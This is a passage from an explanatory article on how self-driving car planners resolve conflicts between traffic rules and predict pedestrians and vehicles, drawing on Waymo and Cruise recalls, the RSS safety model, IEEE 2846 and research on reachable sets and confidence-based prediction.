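| Keeps its speed, moves over 1 m | 0.1% | No impact | 0 | Lane keeping 1 |

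Slowing gently has the worst average collision score of the four, even though it looks considerate. It makes someone ten times as likely to step out and reduces the impact speed by less than 2 m/s.

The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them in no particular order. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.1%, the car passes people walking along the pavement without changing its speed or position, which breaks no other rule. If the designer sets a lower limit, the car moves over if the designer also allows it to deviate 1 metre from its lane, and otherwise brakes hard to a standstill.

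A weighted sum handles this last choice more sensibly. With every weight set to 1 and the average collision score, the totals are about 0.2 for driving on, 1 for moving over, 3.5 for slowing gently and 27 for stopping. Raising the weight on collisions above about 4.5 makes moving over the best option. The hard stop could be the best option only if engineers gave a metre of lane deviation a weight above 27. A strictly ranked list does not compare the sizes of the two violations, so it ignores that one is slight and the other violent.

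The 0.1% tolerance is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each group of pedestrians separately. With the example's numbers, a fleet that passed 1,000 such groups a day would hit somebody about once a day at 54 km/h. Under the percentile measure, the same probability would be acceptable at twice the speed, because the measure doesn't reflect how bad the rarest outcomes are. Wongpiromsarn also describes a measure that averages the worst cases, so it does reflect their severity.

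The example leaves out other traffic, which makes moving over look safer than it may be. Wongpiromsarn based it on a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

### An invented conflict at a school bus

In an invented example, a car has stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The penalty for leaving before the arm folds away is 10 points, applied once. The penalty for impeding a priority vehicle, a group that includes buses, is 1 point per second. The software wrongly concludes that the bus is trying to move and that the car is in its way.

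A weighted planner that keeps a running total waits for 10 seconds. After that, the penalty for impeding the bus exceeds the penalty for leaving, and the car drives past the stop arm. A planner that looks ahead may leave sooner. If it forecasts that the bus will stand there for another 15 seconds, the penalty is 15 for waiting and 10 for leaving, so it leaves at once. Engineers could raise the penalty for leaving to 1,000, which would keep the car in place for almost 17 minutes, long enough for nearly every school stop. But they would have to foresee the conflict and make a similar adjustment for every other pair of rules that might clash.

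A planner that ranks the school bus rule higher waits until the bus folds its stop arm away. The software's mistake about impeding the bus does no harm, because no score on the lower rule can change the result. But ranking protects children only if the engineers get the order right. If the two rules were reversed, the car would leave immediately, even sooner than it would under the weighted planner with the running total.

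### Waymo's school bus recall

A similar conflict arose on real roads in autumn 2025. Waymo described it in a recall filing published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software had determined that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way.

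The school bus label triggered both the legal duty to stop and Waymo's own rule against holding up buses, which are both category-based rules. They usually don't conflict, because a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move. They conflicted in this case because a forecast of the bus's behaviour was wrong.

The feature for priority vehicles existed before the problem did. According to Waymo, the cars began to behave this way only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. The priorities may have been wrong for some time without causing harm, because the older prediction software did not trigger the conflict. Testing the new prediction software on its own might also have missed the problem, since the danger came from how another part of the system used the predictions.

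Waymo does not say in the filing whether its planner used weights, a ranked list or something else. It does say that the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In early December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

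The company also pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is a reasonable point about risk, but it does not make passing the bus acceptable. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and its stop arm out, whether or not they can see a child. A child may come out from behind the bus too late for anyone to react. The law therefore adds a margin of safety for what drivers and sensors cannot see, and a planner that responds only to visible danger would remove it.

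The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo cars. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter about one of them, in which a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road".

Other incidents had other causes. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came from a side street and crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Ranking the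 rules correctly would not have helped if the software did not detect that the bus rule applied. The children and the crossing arm at the front of the bus were reasons to wait even if the lights were not visible.

### After the fix

The Austin district did not rely on the fix and asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children were getting on and off buses. This would have been a hard limit on the whole fleet. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By 5 December the district had counted 20 incidents and Atlanta's schools six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A district spokesman said the 20th citation came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed.

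A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person advising the software from Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading, and nobody was hit.

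The planner may have ranked its rules correctly that morning. Once the software accepted the wrong answer, the school bus rule no longer applied, so there was no conflict to settle. The car was already waiting in the safest position available, and that one-word answer was enough for it to drive on. Asking a second person, or continuing to wait while the cameras showed a stop arm, would have delayed an empty car a little. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

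In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

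That reply is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and the authorities to act on it, and American schools close for much of the summer. Without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in that time, nobody outside Waymo can judge how many they handled correctly. The pattern of incidents is also hard to reconcile with a single cause that Waymo removed in November 2025. The fix may well have corrected the priority error while mistakes by sensors, software or remote staff continued to cause the same illegal manoeuvre.

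### Two safety rules in conflict

In the school bus case, something like courtesy took priority over a safety rule. A 2026 recall involved a harder conflict, between two safety rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

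In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs because they did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed these events to wrong priorities, failed recognition or both, so the filing does not show how many were ranking errors.

Moving away from debris or a slow vehicle is usually good driving, and so is staying out of a lane where people are working. When these conflict, an instruction to put safety first doesn't settle which to choose. The right choice depends on how severe and how likely each danger is. The remedy gave construction zones higher priority relative to other hazards and improved how the software recognised them. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is useful even if the priorities are still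 wrong, because it gives workers and the software more time to react.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway operations in all its markets. The DMV in effect replaced a priority that the software handled badly with a hard limit.

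On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company was still working on a remedy and had no reports of resulting collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It described the circumstances only as unusual, so it is unclear whether priorities were again at fault. A second recall filed that day followed a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A rule that ranks an officer's signals above the traffic lights must still apply when the car temporarily can't see the officer.

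### Crossing a solid line for a cyclist

Conflicts between law and convenience, or between law and safety, are far more common than active closures. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about one such conflict, in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in view.

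Only one expert, the sole specialist in the legal side of automated driving, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six argued that it should overtake, citing frustrated passengers, disrupted traffic and the stress for a cyclist of having a car close behind. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that cars should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions.

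This is modest evidence for letting cars break the law. The researchers asked what the car would do, and the experts volunteered their views on what it should do. Some also assumed that a human driver could take over, which a passenger in a robotaxi cannot do. The experts also disagreed about what safety required. Some thought overtaking was the risk, while others worried about the effects of holding up traffic.

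Ranking safety above law creates a further problem in this case. Road authorities often paint a double line where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake, so the lane may look empty only because the view is too short. A planner that treats the line as a mere legal formality ignores safety information that its sensors may not be able to replace. The case for crossing is much stronger where the car can see a long, straight stretch of empty road.

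The law can also conflict with safe driving. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit creates large speed differences, while matching the traffic makes any crash worse. A rulebook can specify which rule takes priority without establishing which choice would hurt fewer people.

### When strict ranking fails

A strict ranking can stop a car from doing its job. If the top rule is to minimise collision risk, with no threshold, the best trajectory is often to stay parked. One expert in the cyclist study said that insisting on zero risk could mean no movement at all. Risk scores are also rarely exactly equal, so the planner would hardly ever reach the rules for progress and comfort, and a one-in-a-billion difference in collision risk would outweigh an hour's delay.

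Treating risks below a threshold as zero keeps them from overriding lower-ranked rules. But with a threshold of 0.1%, for example, the planner will accept a 0.09% chance of hitting someone to save a passenger a slight jolt, and reject a 0.11% chance whatever the benefit. Weights inside each level of a rulebook can make that rejection less absolute, though engineers then have to choose the weights.

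A fixed ranking of rules can also leave a car blocking the road. If a school bus breaks down with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, a car that ranks the bus rule first will wait until somebody intervenes, and so will everyone behind it. A time limit on the wait would let the car move but would reintroduce the mistake from the invented example. It is probably better to have a human decide, with stronger safeguards against a wrong answer than there were in Austin.

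Many planners mix the three forms for these reasons. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes one for overtaking a cyclist. Its formula includes a hard limit that keeps the car in a safe region, and its path search uses a weighted cost that includes traffic rules. A supervisor then scores the car's behaviour between 0 and 1 from the perspectives of the driver, the cyclist and the people who make traffic rules, and triggers a new plan if any score falls below its threshold.

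In the researchers' settings, the rule-makers' score is still 0.82 when the car is 1 metre over the centre line, and 0.67 when it is 2 metres over. The driver's score starts to fall once the car has followed the cyclist closely for too long, and it keeps falling with every further second. With suitable thresholds, the planner would stay behind the cyclist for a while and then look for a way round, which is sensible on an open road. At a school bus, the same falling score would eventually lead the planner to drive past the stop arm, unless a hard limit or a higher-ranked rule prevented this.

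## Setting expectations by class of road user

The planner can apply its ranked rules only if it has some expectation of what other people will do. When the car has just detected someone, it has no tracking history for them, so it has to base that expectation mainly on the person's road-user class.

A planner can't allow for everything that is physically possible. A woman walking along the pavement, two metres from the path of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), could turn and sprint into the road. If she accelerated at 3 m/s², as a sprinter can, she would reach the car's path in a little over a second. The car would travel 17 metres in that time, and it needs more than 20 to stop, even with hard braking. A planner that allowed for this would have to slow the car to a crawl past everyone on the pavement. Human drivers assume that people on pavements mostly stay there and that the car in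 front will not stop dead. A planner needs these assumptions expressed as numbers, which differ by class because a pedestrian can step sideways, unlike a car, but can't move as fast as traffic.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Like D'Amato and colleagues, they start from the legal duty of care, and they interpret it as a duty to prepare for the worst that others might reasonably do. For a car following another in the same lane, this gives a minimum gap:

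$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the rear car, *v*<sub>f</sub> is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. Under the model's assumptions, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*<sub>max,accel</sub> while it responds and then brakes at *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

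The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. With both cars at 15 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, rear-car acceleration of 2 m/s², rear-car braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s², the sum is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

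If the object ahead is standing still, or is a moving car that could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 39.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a planner that assumed no limit on the front car's braking would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and normal traffic could not flow. At this speed, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,760 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,200 with the longer one.

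The shorter gap depends on the front car slowing no faster than the formula assumes. If the front car ran into something and stopped instantly, a rear car that was 25.7 metres behind and did exactly what the formula assumes would hit it at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The rear car could avoid the collision by braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, so the cautious figure for its brakes provides some margin.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car its response time, then requires it to brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car respects the braking limit and doesn't reverse. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest one, which keeps the calculation manageable in dense traffic.

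### How the model treats pedestrians

RSS uses the same method for pedestrians but changes the numbers, the possible routes and who has priority. A vehicle on a marked road follows its lane, but a pedestrian standing on a residential street could set off in any direction, so the model covers straight routes in all of them. With a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 m/s² on both acceleration and braking, she would cover 50 cm before stopping. The car therefore has to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her.

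These numbers hold only if she notices the danger and stops, which a toddler or someone reading a phone may not do. The acceleration limit is also based on an ordinary person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt.

Their example of a person running along a residential street at 10 km/h appears to contain an error. They say that, with the same parameters, cars should not enter the runner's route less than about 15 metres ahead of her, but the formula gives about 5 metres. The figure matters because under RSS the runner is responsible if a car enters her route beyond that distance and she fails to stop.

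Priority depends on the type of road and on any traffic lights. Pedestrians have it on a typical residential street, and cars have it on some roads with pavements. At a crossing where the pedestrian light is red, the car may assume that a person at the kerb will stay there and pass at normal speed. It has to brake if she steps out while it can still stop safely, but if she steps out later, it is "not responsible" for hitting her. This rule assigns blame clearly but gives the car no reason to slow down for someone swaying at the kerb, whereas the US model code's duty of due care towards every pedestrian arguably does.

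### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

RSS is one company's proposal, but in April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions behind any such model. It lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider, and leaves the choice of model to them. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which slides that IEEE (2022) prepared three months before publication define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A sprint from the pavement into traffic is technically possible everywhere, so whether it counts as reasonably foreseeable depends on how often people do it in places like the one the car is driving through.

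The slides cover seven situations, including following another road user, driving alongside one, meeting someone who is crossing, and approaching an intersection with a blocked view. Each situation has a table with columns for pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles. For following, the only assumption is a limit on how hard the road user ahead will brake, which is *a*<sub>max,brake</sub> in the RSS formula. For driving alongside, the assumptions limit sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For someone crossing, they limit speed, response time and how quickly the person can change direction.

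The columns in these tables are almost identical. For example, a pedestrian and a lorry both have a maximum braking rate, shown as a symbol without a value. The classes therefore differ almost entirely in their numbers, which developers have to supply themselves.

IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents. The top speeds reported for pedestrians ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running, which is about as fast as anyone has ever run. The documents also gave 4.0 m/s for jogging and 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker at an intersection. A developer who chooses 1.8 m/s will underestimate the speed of most joggers, while choosing 12.4 m/s would make the car so cautious that it could hardly drive past a pavement.

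Later publications address some of these gaps. A status report from IEEE (2026) lists IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, which gives guidance on using the standard, including how to choose values, update them as a situation develops and check them. In May 2026, the working group also released an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which adds scenarios and road users. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states that the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

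### Reachable sets from class limits

A planner can also use such limits to calculate each road user's reachable set. A standing pedestrian with a top speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of her starting point after two seconds. Raising the top speed to 4.6 m/s increases the radius to 4 metres and doubles the area. In the same time, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² could move between 14 and 34 metres, so its set is long and, if it keeps to its lane, narrow. The planner then looks for a trajectory that stays out of every road user's set at every moment.

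These sets grow quickly with time, and researchers have tried several ways of shrinking them. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a method for cars that computes all the space a car could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. In its example, a car travelling at about 30 m/s is subject to a no-passing sign, so the prediction leaves out illegal overtaking. This gives the planner more room only while the other driver obeys the sign, and the planner has to restore the removed space once it detects a violation.

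A different approach divides pedestrians into narrower groups. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two automated vehicles approaching a person on a zebra crossing, where conventional reachable sets are so large that neither vehicle can proceed. The researchers cut recordings of real pedestrians into short pieces and labelled each with a behaviour mode. To predict where somebody will go, their method selects pieces that match the person's mode, position and heading, and limits the person's predicted velocity to the range found in those pieces. In a test on a public dataset, this gave smaller sets than the conventional method.

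Söderlund and colleagues prove that their sets contain every position the person could reach, provided that the software identifies the mode correctly and the recordings include the full range of movement for that mode. If nobody in the recordings turned back halfway across the road to pick up a glove, the set may not cover that movement. Smaller groups give the car more room to drive, but also more chances to put someone in the wrong group.

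Computing power is another constraint. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) notes that existing methods still need a lot of memory and computing time in complex surroundings and depend on accurate predictions.

### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the difference in speed was small both times, and nobody was hurt.

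According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software in 444 vehicles could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its track. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". The company began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

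The filing gives no other cause and does not describe the path the software predicted, so any further explanation is inference. One plausible explanation is that the software used expectations that suit nearly all vehicles. A pickup normally travels along the line of its body, and a trailer normally follows whatever is pulling it, but this pickup did neither. If so, "vehicle" was the correct label, but the expectations attached to it were wrong for this pickup. That would also explain the second collision, because two cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

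### The articulated bus

The other case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 23 March 2023, one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains the error in more detail than Waymo's filing does. The car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

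The back of a bus does follow the front, but the software went wrong by relying on an assumption about the front section, which it couldn't see, when the rear section directly ahead was slowing down. A simpler system that treated the rear section as a separate box might well have braked sooner, though this is also an inference. Cruise traced the problem to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 of its vehicles two days after the collision.

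### Forecasts and limits

Both recalls concern forecasts of where a vehicle would go. RSS works without knowing whether the front of a bus is still moving, because it sets the following distance by how hard the bus could brake. A car that followed this rule, with a realistic braking limit for buses, should have stayed far enough back. Neither filing indicates whether the company used such a check. The two collisions are therefore stronger evidence against relying on class-based forecasts than against class-based limits.

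Limits also work before the car has observed any behaviour. This matters most for people the car can't see, such as a child behind a parked van, because its sensors can't measure their speed or direction. The IEEE slides include assumptions about road users who may be hidden this way, with limits on how they might move.

Outsiders can also audit limits, because each one is a written number. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the RSS rules prevent collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. The study then translated the proven model into Python code while preserving the proof. After a real crash, an investigator could compare the front car's recorded braking with the limit. If the limit was 8 m/s², the car behind did something wrong if the front car braked at 6, but the assumption was wrong if it braked at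 9. The proof doesn't show whether 8 was a sensible choice.

But a limit works only if the road user stays within it. Someone on an electric scooter can easily travel at 6 m/s, and if the software labels them a pedestrian with a top speed of 1.8 m/s, they will leave their reachable set almost at once. Data also tends to be scarcest for the most unusual road users. IEEE's review summarised values for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and listed other vulnerable road users among the gaps in the literature.

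An object that fits no class has no obvious limits on how it might move. If engineers assume it can move as fast as a car in any direction, the planner will brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. If they assume it will stay still, the planner may drive into the path of a person it failed to recognise. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the software never settled on a correct class on which to base its predictions.

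### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. IEEE slides from early 2022 listed only two such assumptions in regulations. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allowed a system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, the gap in the earlier example grows from 25.7 to 28.5 metres.

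Developers set most of the other values. Companies also dominate the group that writes the standard. According to IEEE, the group's eight active voting members in May 2026 were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, while regulators attended occasionally as observers. It makes sense to involve these companies because they have recorded more road users than anybody else, but they also have an interest in the result. Lowering the assumed maximum braking of the front car from 8 m/s² to 5 m/s² shrinks the gap in the example to 17.3 metres. The self-driving car would get through traffic faster, and the company could describe a crash into the back of a harder-braking car as unforeseeable.

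Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, object that manufacturers rely on simulations to derive such limits, ignore uncertainty and apply the same limits to every event of one type, however serious the consequences. In their example, a ball rolls into a quiet residential street, a child runs after it, and a self-driving car kills the child. If no simulation included this event, a manufacturer using this method would call it unforeseeable, although any driver should expect a child to follow a ball.

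The complaint about simulations seems overstated. The studies in IEEE's review measured real people, and its definition includes credible events that nobody has measured. But the example does show a weakness in limits based on class. A limit for the ball describes how far the ball might roll, and does not lead the car to anticipate a child.

Kraus and colleagues propose a test that US courts use for negligence, known as the Hand formula:

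$$B < P \times L$$

Under the formula, an event counts as foreseeable if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is smaller than the expected loss, which is the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). On the residential street, the burden of stopping when the ball appears is 28,000 in the example's units and the expected loss is about 1.16 million, so the car should have stopped. On a busy highway, stopping abruptly could cause a serious crash from behind, which raises the burden to about 1.88 million. The expected loss there is 870,000, so the same child counts as unforeseeable.

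The highway result shows that the formula measures whether a precaution is worth its cost, not whether anyone could have foreseen the danger. That is useful to a planner, but the answer depends heavily on *P*. The probabilities in the example seem to describe how badly the child would be hurt once the emergency has begun, and leave out how often a child follows a ball into the street. If a child did so less than about 2.4% of the time, the expected loss would fall below 28,000 and the car would be excused under the formula in the residential street too. Someone would still have to collect that figure and put a price on the delay, and Kraus and colleagues would have human experts judge what a reasonable self-driving car does in each scenario.

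## Correcting expectations from observed behaviour

A limit chosen for pedestrians in general has to cover both joggers and people standing still with a phone. Once the car has watched a particular pedestrian for a second or two, the planner can rely partly on how that person moves instead of on the general limit. Researchers have developed several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in how the software responds when someone stops behaving as expected.

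### Projecting the last movement forward

The simplest method takes two positions from the woman's tracking history, works out her velocity and assumes that she will keep it:

$$\hat v = \frac{p_t - p_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}, \qquad \hat p_{t+\tau} = p_t + \tau\,\hat v$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is her position now, Δ*t* is the time between the two measurements and τ is how far ahead in time the software predicts. If she is 4 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, she will reach it in about 2.9 seconds. The calculation doesn't use a label, so it works equally well for a pedestrian, a dog or a runaway shopping trolley.

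Correcting an expectation from observed behaviour takes time. If each measured position is off by about 10 cm, a velocity calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is as large as walking speed. With half a second between them, the error falls to about 0.3 m/s. Real trackers reduce the error by smoothing over many positions, but more smoothing also means the estimate takes longer to reflect a sudden change.

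In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2020), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues found that this simple method could outperform the neural networks of the time on standard recordings of pedestrians. They also found that the older parts of a person's track added almost nothing to the forecast. But those recordings mostly show people walking among other people, and the scores are averages. If someone walks straight for a minute and then turns into the road, the forecast is right for nearly the whole minute but wrong at the turn, when a planner needs it most.

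The method also fails for a woman standing at the kerb. Her velocity is zero, so the forecast leaves her at the kerb forever.

### Assuming that people obey the rules until they break them

Reachable sets avoid that mistake, but sets based only on class limits grow too large to be useful. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) shrinks them for pedestrians by assuming lawful behaviour until somebody breaks a rule, much as the no-passing example did for cars.

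The method begins with the person's measured position *p*<sub>0</sub> and velocity *v*<sub>0</sub>. If she can accelerate in any direction at up to *a*, then after *t* seconds she must be inside a circle:

$$\| p - (p_0 + v_0 t) \| \le \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

The software then removes the places where a law-abiding pedestrian would not go, such as the carriageway away from a crossing. Finally, it compares the pedestrian's actual movements with the rules it assumed she would follow. When she breaks one, the software removes that restriction, and the set of places she might go expands into the road.

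The correction can come too late. For example, a woman might be walking along the pavement half a metre from the kerb, with the side of the car's path a metre beyond it. If she turns and accelerates towards the road at 2 m/s², her set expands only when she crosses the kerb, 0.7 seconds later. She reaches the car's path half a second after that. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres in that half-second, far less than it needs to stop.

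A planner could treat a turn of the body or a sideways step as the first sign of a breach, which would give it most of the missing 0.7 seconds. But it would also brake for people stepping round a lamp post.

Koschi and Althoff (2021) extended the approach to vehicles, cyclists and people hidden from view in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*. They tested it on a real car and claim that it allows self-driving vehicles to "never cause accidents". A pedestrian who runs out illegally, too late for the widened set to help, can still die, but the car would not count as having caused the accident.

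### Lowering confidence in a model of a person

A set changes abruptly when someone breaks a rule. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, make the change gradual. Their robot has a model of what a person is trying to do and a separate estimate of how far to trust that model. Each possible action *u* in situation *x* gets a score *Q*, which is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of the action is

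$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

where β is the confidence. When β is large, the model predicts that the person will nearly always take the best action for that goal. When β is zero, every action is equally likely and the model is useless. The robot doesn't know β, so it spreads its belief *b* over several values and updates that belief after each observation with Bayes' rule:

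$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)$$

In this invented example, a woman is walking along the pavement, and β is either 3 or 0. Her goal in the model is a bus stop straight ahead. At each step she can go forward (score 0), towards the road (−1) or away from it (−1). If β is 3, the probability of a step towards the road is *e*<sup>−3</sup> / (1 + 2*e*<sup>−3</sup>), or 4.5%. If β is 0, it is 33.3%. The software starts with a 90% probability that β is 3.

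She steps towards the road. The two products are 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.041 and 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033. Dividing the first by their sum gives 55%, so a single step lowers the software's confidence in its model from 90% to 55%. The table continues the calculation.

| What the car has seen | Trust in the model | Chance that her next step is towards the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 7% |
| One step towards the road | 55% | 17% |
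| Two steps towards the road | 14% | 29% |
| Two steps towards the road, then one forward | 31% | 24% |
| Two steps towards the road, then four forward | 90% | 7% |

With these numbers, about two ordinary steps cancel one surprising step. That ratio seems sensible for a planner, but it follows entirely from the chosen scores and values of β.

Even after the pedestrian takes two steps towards the road, the forecast gives only a 29% chance of a third. Low confidence spreads the prediction evenly in all directions, because the software has evidence that its model is wrong but no better model to use. Constant-velocity prediction is crude, but it would have forecast her entering the road. A planner could sensibly run both methods and respond to the worse forecast.

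Fisac and colleagues tested their method with a small drone flying near pedestrians. A drone can hover while it waits for a better estimate, but a car in traffic has fewer harmless options.

A later approach drops the model of the person's goals and watches only the size of the forecasting errors. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023), Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues put a region around each forecast that should contain the true position in, for example, 90% of cases, and adjust it as the results come in. The permitted miss rate α follows a simple rule:

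$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The term err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the latest position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the region adapts. With a 10% target and γ at 0.05, one miss lowers the permitted miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the region. Nine successes bring the rate back to 10%. The rule works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can interpret, but it controls only the share of misses over a long run, and the misses could all come when someone turns into the road. Dixit and colleagues tested the rule on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee.

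### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

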